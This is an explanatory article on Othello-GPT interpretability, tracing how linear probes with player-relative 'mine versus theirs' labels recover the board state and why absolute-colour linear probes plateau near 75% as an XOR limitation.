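# The linear "mine versus theirs" encoding of the board in Othello-GPT

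## Othello-GPT and the first probes of its board

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in the two-player board game Othello. It is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and was trained only on lists of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to study a disputed question about language models in a setting simple enough to check. Some researchers held that a network which only learns to continue sequences memorises correlations among symbols, while others suspected that it forms an internal model of the process that produces the sequences. In Othello that process is play on a board, so the question became whether the network's activations encode the current position.

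Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's activations encode the state of the board, though apparently in a form too complicated for a linear map to read. In 2023, Neel Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear map is enough if each disc is labeled by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by color.

### The game

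Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one face and white on the other. Letters A to H name the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on D4 and E5 and black on E4 and D5. Black moves first.

A move places one disc on an empty square and must flank at least one opposing disc, so that an unbroken line of opposing discs runs along a row, column or diagonal from the new disc to another disc of the mover's colour. The opposing discs in every such line then flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot flank anything passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and whoever has more discs wins. Discs never leave the board, so a filled square stays filled and the four centre squares are never empty.

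Suppose Black opens with D3. Directly below it is the white disc on D4, and below that the black disc on D5, so D4 turns black. Black now holds D3, D4, D5 and E4, and White holds only E5. White has three legal replies: C3 flanks D4 along the diagonal that ends at E5, C5 flanks D5 along row 5, and E3 flanks E4 down column E. If White chooses C3, D4 turns white again. The record of the game then reads "D3, C3", and D4 has changed colour twice without appearing in it. (Li and colleagues list Black's possible openings as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which fit the mirror image of this starting position. The game is otherwise the same.)

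*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes games of this kind by three objects: a starting board, a rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and a rule that gives the new board after any move. Anyone who has all three can replay a list of moves and recover the board after each move, but Othello-GPT receives none of them.

### The model

The vocabulary of Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and a game is a sequence of at most 60 of them. The tokens don't include the colour of the disc played. There is no token for a pass, so when one player has to pass, the sequence continues with a second move by the other. Each token starts as a random vector, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5.

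The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and it represents each position in the move list as a vector of 512 numbers. It has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million random synthetic games and kept almost 3.8 million more for validation. They also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, but the figures below are for the version trained on synthetic games.

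According to Nanda, a program generated the synthetic games by choosing every move uniformly at random from the legal ones, so skill plays no part in the task. After D3, the best possible prediction assigns a probability of one third each to C3, C5 and E3 and zero to the other 57 tokens. A network can only predict correctly in general if it somehow takes account of which discs lie where. Nanda considers the board considerably harder to compute in Othello than in chess because one move can change the colour of discs several squares away.

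On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it on 20 million games that excluded one of the four openings, and therefore a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Memorising whole move lists cannot explain this result, but the network might still use shortcuts that don't track the full board. Cao and colleagues applied a more demanding measure, the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves. Averaged over 1,000 games, this total grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

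### The residual stream and the probes

The natural place to look for a board inside a transformer is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use for the vector that every layer adds to. Othello-GPT keeps one such vector, x, for each position in the move list. It begins as the embedding of the move at that position, which is a list of 512 learned numbers. Each layer then makes two additions. The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at its own position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps in layer l roughly as follows:

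x(mid) = x(l) + the sum of all attention head outputs

x(l+1) = x(mid) + MLP(x(mid))

After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. A final matrix converts it into 60 scores, one per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Attention heads have no access to later moves. The prediction of the third move in a game that begins D3, C3 therefore comes from the vector at the second position, and anything the network has computed about the board can affect the prediction only through that vector.

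A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these vectors while the network itself stays fixed. Replaying the moves gives the true board at each position, and the probe learns to predict it from x. Li and colleagues tried two kinds. For a given square, a linear probe has the form

p(x) = softmax(W x)

where W is a matrix with 3 rows and 512 columns. Each row is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, one for each possible label of the square. Multiplying x by a row measures how far x extends in that direction, softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities, and the highest score determines the answer. The choice between black and white thus depends only on whether x lies on one side or the other of a flat boundary. For the whole board, as Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*,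 count them, there are 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

The nonlinear probe inserts one hidden layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

Here W₂ maps the 512 numbers to H hidden units, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and W₁ maps the result to three scores. Because of the ReLU, the boundary between two labels can bend, and the probe can detect combinations of properties that a single matrix cannot. Kenneth Li writes in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient) that he and his colleagues trained 64 of these probes independently, one per square.

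The difference between linear and nonlinear probes matters because, as Elhage and colleagues stress, each layer of a transformer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map. If a linear probe can recover a property, the next layer can access it directly too. If only a nonlinear probe can recover it, getting the property from the stored vector takes further computation.

### What the probes found

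Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe to label each square black, white or empty, an absolute coding of the board. Telling empty squares from occupied ones is easy in principle, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name appears in the move list, which is a linear function of the input. Colour is harder to determine because it depends on who placed the disc and on every later move that flipped it.

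The table gives the percentage of squares that Li and colleagues' probes mislabelled after five of the eight layers, for the trained network and for one with random weights.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Linear, random weights | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Nonlinear, trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
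| Nonlinear, random weights | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |

The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, or about 13 of the 64. This is far better than always answering "empty", which is wrong roughly half the time (the paper gives 47% in one place and 53% in another). But a linear probe had an error rate of only 27% on a network with random weights, which preserves some information about the moves by accident, so by this measure training had added very little.

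The nonlinear probe's error, by contrast, fell layer by layer to 1.7% after layer 7, about one square per board. On the random network, it barely improved on the linear probe. Li and colleagues repeated the experiments 100 times with different random seeds, and the error rates varied by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Later studies found slightly higher error for the linear probe. Nanda and colleagues obtained at most 75% accuracy with these labels, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, obtained 74%, so the linear probe's error rate is roughly a fifth to a quarter.

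With a moderate number of hidden units, the nonlinear probes were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for some time but not for very long. Li and colleagues infer a period of uncertainty before the network's representation catches up with a change on the board, and some forgetting later.

High accuracy does not by itself show that the network uses what a probe finds. Li and colleagues therefore ran interventions, in which they altered the activations during a prediction and checked whether the output changed accordingly. For each test they took a partial game and chose a target board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square. They then adjusted the vector at the last position by gradient descent,

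x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the target board, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back information from before the change.

If the network relies on this representation, its predictions should follow the altered board. For example, turning D4 from black back to white in the position after D3 makes C3 illegal for White and makes D2, D6 and F4 legal. Li and colleagues compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the target board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, errors averaged 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. Over another 1,000 positions that legal play cannot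 reach, they averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more striking because these boards cannot have occurred in training.

### Two explanations

Li and colleagues concluded that the network maintains a representation of the board which appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda set out two explanations that fit the data. The network may have stored the colour of each disc in a form that no linear map could read but that its later layers could use directly, as Li and colleagues concluded. Or it may have stored some simpler properties linearly, with the last step of the computation, combining them into black and white, performed by the probe's hidden layer rather than by the network.

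A sufficiently powerful probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and replay the game itself. The results on random weights make this very unlikely here, because the same kind of probe failed on a network that also retains traces of the moves. However, the network might still compute most of the board state and leave one small operation to the probe. The interventions do not rule this out either. Gradient descent changes whatever the probe depends on, so it would have altered simpler linear properties just as effectively as a nonlinear code. Nanda nonetheless counted the success of the interventions as moderate evidence for the nonlinear account, against his own expectation.

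Whether the board is encoded linearly affects how easily researchers can work out how the network computes it. The residual stream is a sum, so any linear function of it splits into separate contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP. This lets them trace a linearly stored property back to the components that wrote it. A nonlinear code can't be split up this simply. It would also have been a clear counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Nanda settled the question in favour of a linear code by labelling discs by player, mine or theirs, instead of by colour.

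## Labelling discs by player instead of colour

Relative coding labels each square from the point of view of the player who moves next. A disc of that player's colour is "mine", a disc of the other colour is "theirs", and a square without a disc is "empty". To compare this with absolute coding, write b = 1 for a black disc, b = −1 for a white disc and b = 0 for an empty square, and let σ be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The relative label of the square is then

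r = σ b

where 1 stands for mine, −1 for theirs and 0 for empty. Since b = σ r holds too, anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either coding into the other without loss. The only difference is a sign, but it applies to every disc on the board at once, and in a game without passes it changes after every move.

The table shows both codings before and after Black opens with D3.

| Square | Colour before | Relative label before (Black to move) | Colour after | Relative label after (White to move) |
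|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | empty | empty | black | theirs |
| D4 | white | theirs | black | theirs |
| D5 | black | mine | black | theirs |
| E4 | black | mine | black | theirs |
| E5 | white | theirs | white | mine |

D5, E4 and E5 keep their colour but change their relative label. D4 is the only disc that flips, and its relative label stays the same. A flipped disc keeps its relative label whenever the turn passes to the opponent, because the flip reverses b and the change of turn reverses σ. If White replies with C3, D4 becomes white again and is still "theirs", now from Black's point of view.

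Some papers describe the rule in a way that seems to contradict the table. Nanda and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both write that black discs belong to the current player at odd timesteps and white discs at even ones, because they count positions from zero. D3 is at position 0, after which White moves next and white discs are "mine". White's reply is at position 1, after which black discs are "mine". Counted by the number of moves played, black discs are "mine" after an even number. Both versions fail after a pass, which shifts the parity, so Cao and colleagues replay each game to find out whose turn it is.

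### How Nanda found the relative code

Nanda came across the relative code while studying individual neurons, the 2,048 hidden units inside each MLP. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, which made a particular square illegal that had been legal before. He then ran the network on the altered game while resetting one neuron at a time to the value it had in the original game, a technique called activation patching. Resetting a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored 75% of the score that the square had lost. (Nanda numbers the layers from zero, so this is the sixth of the eight.)

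Nanda ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 30 positions, about 1% of the total, where this neuron was most active. Some of these boards had a white disc on D2 and a black disc on E3, and others had the reverse. (Nanda numbers the squares from zero, so he writes D1 and E2.) Within a game the neuron was active on every other move, but these were the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others, so no fixed pattern of colours could describe its behaviour. Nanda then reversed the colours on every second move before averaging the boards, which showed that the disc on D2 always belonged to the opponent and the disc on E3 to the player about to move. If C1 is empty, this arrangement makes it a legal move, since a disc there would flank the one on D2. The neuron's output also raises the score of C1.

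Almost all of the neuron's high activations occur on boards with this arrangement, but the neuron is inactive on many boards that have it. It also slightly raises the score of D2, which is occupied and so can't be a legal move. This imperfect match still led Nanda to suspect that linear probes had failed because the players take turns, and he tested this directly.

He trained one linear probe on positions where Black moves next and another on positions where White does, both using the residual stream after the seventh layer. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network seemed to behave differently. The labels were still black, white and empty, but when Black always moves next, "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs, so each probe was in effect learning a relative code. Both reached almost perfect accuracy.

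Comparing the two probes was more informative. For each square, Nanda subtracted each probe's row for white from its row for black to get the direction in activation space that separates the two colours. If the network stored colour, this direction would be roughly the same in both probes. If it stored ownership along a direction v pointing from "theirs" to "mine", the direction should be v in the probe for Black's turns and −v in the probe for White's turns, when black discs are "theirs". The two directions were nearly negatives of each other. Each probe also worked well on the other's positions once Nanda swapped its black and white predictions, though less well in the corners.

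The near-negation makes it unlikely that the model uses two separate codes, one for each player's turns. High accuracy on each half of the positions would not have ruled that out. The directions also seem fairly stable across layers. Nanda's probes, trained after the seventh layer, worked well after the fifth without retraining, though less well after the fourth and the eighth.

### Accuracy by layer

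In their follow-up paper, Nanda and colleagues used a single probe per layer for all positions and gave it relative labels. They probed the network that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games. They trained the probes on 3.5 million games, used another 512 to decide when to stop training, and tested the probes on a further 1,000. About 100,000 training samples were enough.

In the paper's results by layer, the first column appears to mean different things in different rows. The paper labels its columns x⁰ to x⁷ and defines x⁰ as the embedding, before any layer has run. In that column the relative probe has an accuracy of 90.9%. But the embedding can only reflect the latest move and its place in the game, and elsewhere in the paper a probe on it distinguishes empty from occupied squares with only 76.8% accuracy. A probe that gets the full three-way label right on 90.9% of squares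 must also distinguish empty from occupied correctly on at least that many, so the 90.9% figure can't belong to the embedding.

Nanda and colleagues' relative row most likely starts after the first layer, while their absolute linear row starts at the embedding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), a replication that numbers the layers from one, supports this alignment. Its relative probe is 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 94.8% after the second, which matches Nanda and colleagues' relative row from x⁰ onwards. Its absolute probe is 75.7% accurate after the first layer, close to Nanda and colleagues' 74.8% under x¹ and far from their 62.2% under x⁰. The nonlinear row begins at x¹ with 88.6%, close to the 88.7% accuracy that corresponds to Li and colleagues' 11.3% error after the first layer. The table below aligns the figures accordingly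 and gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe applied after | Nanda and colleagues, absolute linear | Nanda and colleagues, absolute nonlinear | Nanda and colleagues, relative linear | Hazineh and colleagues, absolute linear | Hazineh and colleagues, relative linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 62.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Layer 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| Layer 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
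| Layer 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| Layer 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| Layer 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| Layer 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| Layer 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| Layer 8 | – | – | 99.5 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

A linear probe with relative labels is more accurate than the nonlinear probe with absolute labels after every layer for which both figures exist. At its best it mislabels 0.4% of squares, or about one square in every four boards. The best nonlinear probe mislabels 1.3%, a little under one square per board, and the absolute linear probe mislabels about 16 squares per board. The relative probe has no hidden layer to combine simpler properties, so the network itself must have done nearly all of the computation of the board. This is strong evidence for the second of Nanda's two explanations, in which the original nonlinear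 probe performed the last step of the computation.

The relative probe also becomes more accurate with depth. It gets about six squares per board wrong after the first layer, about two after the third and fewer than one after the fifth. The absolute probe's accuracy stays near 75% throughout, because the direction that marks a black disc reverses with every turn. A researcher who used only the absolute probe would conclude that the network learns almost nothing about the board after its first layer.

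Hazineh and colleagues trained their own network, with the same number of layers and attention heads as the original, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of weights. For the original network, Cao and colleagues obtained accuracies between 99.4% and 99.5% after each of the last three layers, on 1,000 games that the probe had not seen. All these figures are averages over whole games. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy falls towards the end of a game, and they could not tell whether the network fails to compute the late boards correctly or doesn't need all their details.

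### Smaller networks

Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer, on more than 20 million random games. They measured how often the networks predicted a legal move, using 29,500 predictions from 500 further games. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and the best larger network did so 99.9% of the time.

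Linear probes with relative labels worked on all of these networks, including those with a single layer. Accuracy depended mainly on how many layers had already run and hardly at all on how many remained. After the first layer, it was similar in networks with one, four and eight layers. The relative code therefore doesn't require a deep network. Whether the shallowest networks use the code is less certain, because the interventions of Hazineh and colleagues had the expected effect in a network with four layers and one head but not in one with a single layer.

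### Two directions per square

A linear probe uses three directions per square, but three labels need only two. Write the probe's rows for a square as m for mine, t for theirs and e for empty. The probability of "mine" is then

p(mine) = exp(m·x) / (exp(m·x) + exp(t·x) + exp(e·x))

Adding the same vector u to all three rows multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(u·x), so the probability doesn't change. Only the differences between rows matter, and three rows have just two independent differences. Nanda chose these:

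d = m − t

g = e − ½m − ½t

The first direction, d, separates "mine" from "theirs", and the second, g, separates empty squares from occupied ones. Together they determine the probe's output. "Empty" scores higher than "mine" when (g − ½d)·x is positive, and higher than "theirs" when (g + ½d)·x is positive, so the probe outputs "empty" exactly when g·x is greater than ½|d·x|. Otherwise it outputs "mine" if d·x is positive and "theirs" if d·x is negative. Nanda described his choice of g as not especially principled. Other contrasts between empty and occupied squares are possible, but they would also give two directions.

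If every direction gets its own dimension, the board takes up 124 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. Each square needs two, except the four centre squares, which are never empty and need only d. Nanda called this a major investment for the network, which has to fit everything else it computes into the same vector, but he thought some of the directions probably overlap.

Results from Lee and colleagues support both numbers. They took an ordinary linear probe with 192 directions and replaced its matrix with the closest approximation of a lower rank, meaning that the probe could use only that many independent directions. With a rank of 120 it kept an accuracy of 99%, and with a rank of 80 it fell to 85%. They also trained a probe with a more constrained form,

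score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)

in which each square s has a vector r(s) of 52 numbers, each label c has a vector f(c) of two numbers, and a linear map computes the 52 × 2 matrix B from the activations. This probe also reached 99%. It needed at least two numbers per label to do so, and when Lee and colleagues examined the label vectors it had learned, one axis separated empty from occupied and the other separated the current player from the opponent. B contains only 104 numbers, so the probe can read the board from somewhat fewer dimensions than two per square. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores squares and labels as separate factors.

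Cao and colleagues used a probe of the same form to measure how far a single flip shifts a square's representation along the axis between "mine" and "theirs". They collected 1,000 positions in which a move flipped exactly one disc, and in each they compared that move with another legal move by the same player that did not flip the disc. After the flip the disc is "theirs" for the next player, and without it the disc is "mine". The difference between the probe's scores for the two labels changed by 13.98 on average, which multiplies the odds of one label against the other by more than a million. Both versions of the game have the same earlier moves and the same player to move, so the change reflects the ownership of that disc and can't come from the alternation of turns.

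### The empty direction

Emptiness is much easier for the network to compute than the other property, because it depends only on which moves have been played. The network only has to pass that information to every later position, which attention heads can do in the first layer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation on the network's weights. An attention head multiplies the vector at an earlier position by a matrix V, which reduces it to 64 numbers, and then by a matrix O, which turns the result back into 512 numbers for the residual stream. For a move a with embedding E(a), the head therefore adds a multiple of

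played(a) = E(a) V O

to the vector at each later position that attends to a. If the network represents emptiness as the absence of this signal, played(a) should point in the opposite direction to the probe's row for an empty square a. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Comparing the heads of the first layer with the probe, Nanda and colleagues found an average of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.035 in either direction, as Cao and colleagues note, so a match this close can't be a coincidence. The empty direction is, to a good approximation, the reverse of a "played" direction that the network gets from the embedding in a single linear step.

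Probe accuracy changes at the same point. A probe tells empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads run, and with 98.9% accuracy immediately after, before the first MLP. So halfway through its first layer, the network has almost finished computing which squares are empty. Most of the errors that remain after that layer must be about who owns a disc, and most of the improvement over the next five or six layers comes from working that out.

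In a second test, Nanda and colleagues used activations from actual games. They took 4,569 partial games containing the move A4 and replaced that move with a different one, keeping the games legal. They then projected the output of each first-layer attention head onto the empty direction for A4 and compared the results for the original and altered games. Which heads carried the information depended on who had played the move. Heads 4 and 7 attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and heads 1, 3 and 8 only to moves by the opponent. So although whether a square is empty doesn't depend on which player moved, the first layer already processes the evidence for it separately for each player.

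The direction that a probe finds for emptiness also depends on the layer where it is trained. Nanda's probe, trained after the seventh layer, had an empty direction close to the one the final matrix uses to score a move on the same square. A move is legal only on an empty square, so by that stage a high score for a square is good evidence that it is empty, and the probe had probably learned to use that score. Nanda noticed this when several neurons in the fifth layer seemed to be computing that particular squares were empty, much later than the network should have needed to. Their outputs matched the scoring directions even more closely than the empty ones, which suggests that the neurons were helping to predict legal moves.

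## Why a linear probe cannot read black and white

Othello-GPT's activations contain nearly complete information about who owns each disc, and a disc's colour follows from its ownership and which player moves next. Linear probes with absolute labels still stay near 75% accuracy because colour is the product of ownership and turn, and a linear probe can add its inputs but can't multiply them.

### Colour as an exclusive-or

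For an occupied square, the colour b, the turn σ and the ownership r are each 1 or −1, and b = σ r, so only four combinations are possible.

| Next to move | σ | Owner | r | Colour | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | mine | 1 | black | 1 |
| Black | 1 | theirs | −1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | mine | 1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | theirs | −1 | black | 1 |

A disc is black when exactly one of the statements "White moves next" and "the disc is mine" is true. This function is called exclusive or (XOR).

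Suppose that the activations contain r and σ along two directions and no other information about colour. A linear probe can then only compute a score of the form

z = αr + βσ + c

and answer "black" when z is positive. The two black rows have the scores α + β + c and −α − β + c, which add up to 2c. The two white rows have α − β + c and −α + β + c, which also add up to 2c. If both black scores are positive, c is positive, and then at least one of the white scores is positive too. No choice of weights gets all four rows right.

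A linear probe can still get three of the four rows right, since the score z = r + σ − 1 is wrong only in the last row. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* similarly notes that a linear probe on a language model can score about 75% on an XOR by computing an "or" instead. In Othello, this would be 75% of the occupied squares, which is a different figure from the 75% that the Othello probes score on the whole board. Since empty squares are easy to identify, a linear probe could in principle label about 87% of the board correctly this way.

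The probes fall short of 87% because researchers train them to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. In the last row, the score r + σ − 1 equals −3, so the only wrong answer is also the most confident of the four. For a linear probe, cross-entropy is convex, so a point where the slope is zero in every direction is the lowest point. When α and β are both zero, the slope in each weight is proportional to the correlation between that input and colour. If the four rows are equally common, half of the black discs are "mine" and half are "theirs", and the same holds for white discs, so ownership has no correlation with colour, and neither does the turn. The best weights are therefore zero, and the trained probe gives every disc even odds of being black or white.

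### Two hidden units are enough

A probe with one hidden layer doesn't have this problem. Two ReLU units compute colour exactly:

b = ReLU(r + σ) + ReLU(−r − σ) − 1

When r and σ are both 1, the first unit outputs 2 and the second 0, so b is 1. When both are −1, the first outputs 0 and the second 2, so b is again 1. When the signs differ, both units output 0 and b is −1. The formula also works for empty squares. There r is 0, so one unit outputs 1 and the other 0, and b is 0.

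The nonlinear probe as Li and colleagues write it has no constant term to supply the −1. Two more units can replace it:

b = ½ [ReLU(r + σ) + ReLU(−r − σ) − ReLU(r − σ) − ReLU(σ − r)]

Four hidden units per square are thus enough to turn ownership into colour, even without a constant.

### Did the nonlinear probe compute an XOR?

Nanda speculated that Li and colleagues' probe extracted the features "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" from the activations and combined them in its hidden layer. He called Othello-GPT "a pathological example for linear probes".

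The conjecture requires the network to represent both ownership and turn. The relative probe shows that it represents ownership, and the attention heads are evidence that it represents the turn. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all heads in the third and fourth layers of their eight-layer network attend either to the moves of the player about to move or to those of the opponent. A head's attention is computed by comparing linear functions of the residual stream. For that attention to alternate with every move, some linear function of the stream has to alternate too, so turn parity must be linearly readable in those layers.

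Garg's results also fit the conjecture. He trained linear and nonlinear probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than earlier studies had used. With relative labels, the nonlinear probe was 98.5% accurate and the linear one 98.6%, so the hidden layer did not help. With absolute labels, the hidden layer raised accuracy from 74.5% to 89.2%. This difference is expected if the hidden layer is needed only to multiply by the turn, but there would be no particular reason for it if the network stored colour in a nonlinear code of its own. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe reached 98.3% with absolute labels, so Garg's probably scored lower because it had too few examples to learn the multiplication well.

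Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes became more accurate as they added hidden units, although two or four should be enough. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because actual activations mix the ±1 values of r and σ with many other signals, and extra units can help average out the interference. Small networks trained by gradient descent also often fail to find an exact solution even when one exists.

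This shows that the probe could have computed an XOR and needed little else. To confirm that it did, someone would have to examine the probe or control its input. One way to control the input would be to train a nonlinear probe on only three numbers per square: the coordinates of the activations along the ownership direction, the empty direction and a direction for the turn. If this probe were as accurate as the one that receives all 512 numbers, the rest of the vector would be unnecessary for determining colour.

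An intervention that reverses only the coordinate for the turn could test the original nonlinear probe more directly. The probe should then swap black and white on every occupied square, because all 64 squares share the same σ. A relative probe's answers should not change. If the nonlinear probe were instead reading a separate code for the colour of each disc, most of its answers should stay the same.

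A third option is to delete the ownership direction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a linear relative probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes were 99.4% accurate on another 10,000 games. The researchers then set the activations to zero along the two directions that determine each probe's answer and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than picking one of three labels at random. They conclude that the network has only one linear representation of the board.

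The figure is oddly low, since a probe that always answers "empty" would do better on ordinary positions. Perhaps the three labels had equal weight, or the new probe failed to learn how common each label is. Either way, a linear probe cannot show whether a nonlinear code for colour survived the deletion. Repeating the experiment with a nonlinear probe and absolute labels would settle that. If Nanda is right, the nonlinear probe should at most recognise empty squares from other squares' activity, and it should guess colour no better than chance.

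### Where the 75% comes from

A linear probe that can't determine colour still scores well above one third, because many squares are empty. After t moves there are 4 + t discs on the board, so over a full game of 60 moves an average of about 34 squares are filled and 30 are empty. A probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc by coin toss gets 30 + 17 = 47 squares right on average, and

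47 / 64 = 73.4%

By the same count, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong on 34 of 64 squares, so its error rate is 53%, not 47%. This resolves the discrepancy about that probe in Li and colleagues' paper. Garg's measurement agrees, since always giving the most common label was 46% accurate.

The estimate of 73.4% is slightly below the scores of the absolute linear probes. Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. report scores between 74.4% and 75.8% from the first layer on, and Garg's 95% confidence interval runs from 73.8% to 75.2%. The estimate assumes that the four rows of the table are equally common, which probably explains some of the difference.

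Black and White move next about equally often, since only passes interrupt the alternation of turns, but "theirs" discs tend to outnumber "mine" because the player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one. After Black's opening move, for example, four of the five discs are "theirs" from White's point of view.

The size of this advantage follows from the rules. If the player who has just moved leads by D discs, and the opponent's reply places one disc and flips f, the opponent then leads by 1 + 2f − D. These two successive leads add up to 1 + 2f, so over a long game without passes, the average lead is the average number of flips per move plus ½. Since every move flips at least one disc, the average lead is at least 1.5 discs.

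A linear probe can use this by labeling every disc "black" after Black has moved and "white" after White has. On average it gets at least 17.75 of the 34 discs right instead of 17, which raises its score to 74.6%. If moves flip two discs on average, the score is 75.4%. Most published figures lie in or near this range, so a probe that reads only which squares are empty and whose turn it is is enough to explain them.

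### Equal strength on both players' turns

The derivation also assumes that the network writes ownership in the same way whoever moves next. Suppose instead that it uses a direction v₁ when Black moves next and v₂ when White does. The contribution of one disc to the residual stream is then r v₁ or r v₂, depending on the turn, and a single expression covers both cases:

½ (v₁ + v₂) r + ½ (v₁ − v₂) b

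The second term contains colour, so any difference between the two directions linearly encodes black and white, even if the network does not use that code.

If v₁ and v₂ differ only in length, the difference hardly improves a probe's accuracy. The ownership and colour terms then lie on the same line, so any score along it that is correct on Black's turns is wrong on White's. But if v₁ and v₂ point in slightly different directions, the probe can use a direction at right angles to v₁ + v₂, along which ownership cancels out and only colour remains.

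A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* proposes this mechanism to explain why linear probes can read the XOR of apparently unrelated features in large language models. For example, two features may rely on some of the same attention heads, so the network writes one slightly differently when the other is present. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can detect a small but systematic difference.

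Othello-GPT seems to have very little of this interference. If v₁ and v₂ differed noticeably in direction, absolute linear probes would score well above 75%. They don't, which is further evidence that the network uses nearly the same ownership directions on both players' turns. Nanda had already inferred this from his separate probes for each player's turns.

### If the network also stored colour

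A network could store both codes, but Othello-GPT very probably does not keep b along a further direction for each square in addition to r. If it did, a linear probe with absolute labels could read b and might be as accurate as the relative probe, but the probe with absolute labels scores near 75%.

Suppose that colour were linearly readable for a fraction q of the discs, and that the probe guessed the rest by coin toss. Its accuracy would be

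73.4% + 26.6% × q

A score of 75% corresponds to a q of about 6%, and the advantage of the player who has just moved accounts for most or all of that. A probe would also detect a faint copy of the colours, because large weights can compensate for a weak signal, unless the copy was so faint that other activity drowned it out. Even partial information would have helped. Garg found that a baseline that records who placed each disc but ignores all flips labels 80% of squares correctly.

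The results from Li and colleagues' own linear probes are harder to reconcile with this account. Their accuracy ranged from 76.9% to 79.6%, which would correspond to a q of between 13% and 23%. This may be because they split individual positions between training and validation, whereas later studies split the data by game. Two positions from the same game can share most of their discs, so the probes may have scored higher because some validation boards were nearly identical to training boards. It is unclear whether this is enough to explain a difference of several percentage points.

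Ownership is also the XOR of colour and turn, since r = σ b. If a network stored colour and turn but not ownership, the absolute linear probe would succeed and the relative one would fail, scoring near 75%. The relative probe's success therefore can't be a by-product of a linear code for colour.

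## Why a player-relative code suits a model that moves for both sides

Othello-GPT stores whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, although a code for colour and turn would contain the same information. The usual explanation is that the network is trained only to predict the next move, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on whether that player is Black or White. Because the players take turns, a network that stored colour would need separate legality checks for Black and White, while one that stores ownership can use the same check on every turn. The network can usually infer whose turn it is from the number of moves played, so ownership should not be much harder to compute than colour.

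Nanda makes a similar argument, as do Hazineh and colleagues, and Nanda and colleagues write that the relative code looks sensible "in hindsight". They all already knew that relative probes work, so they did not predict this result from the explanation. Each step of the explanation therefore needs its own support.

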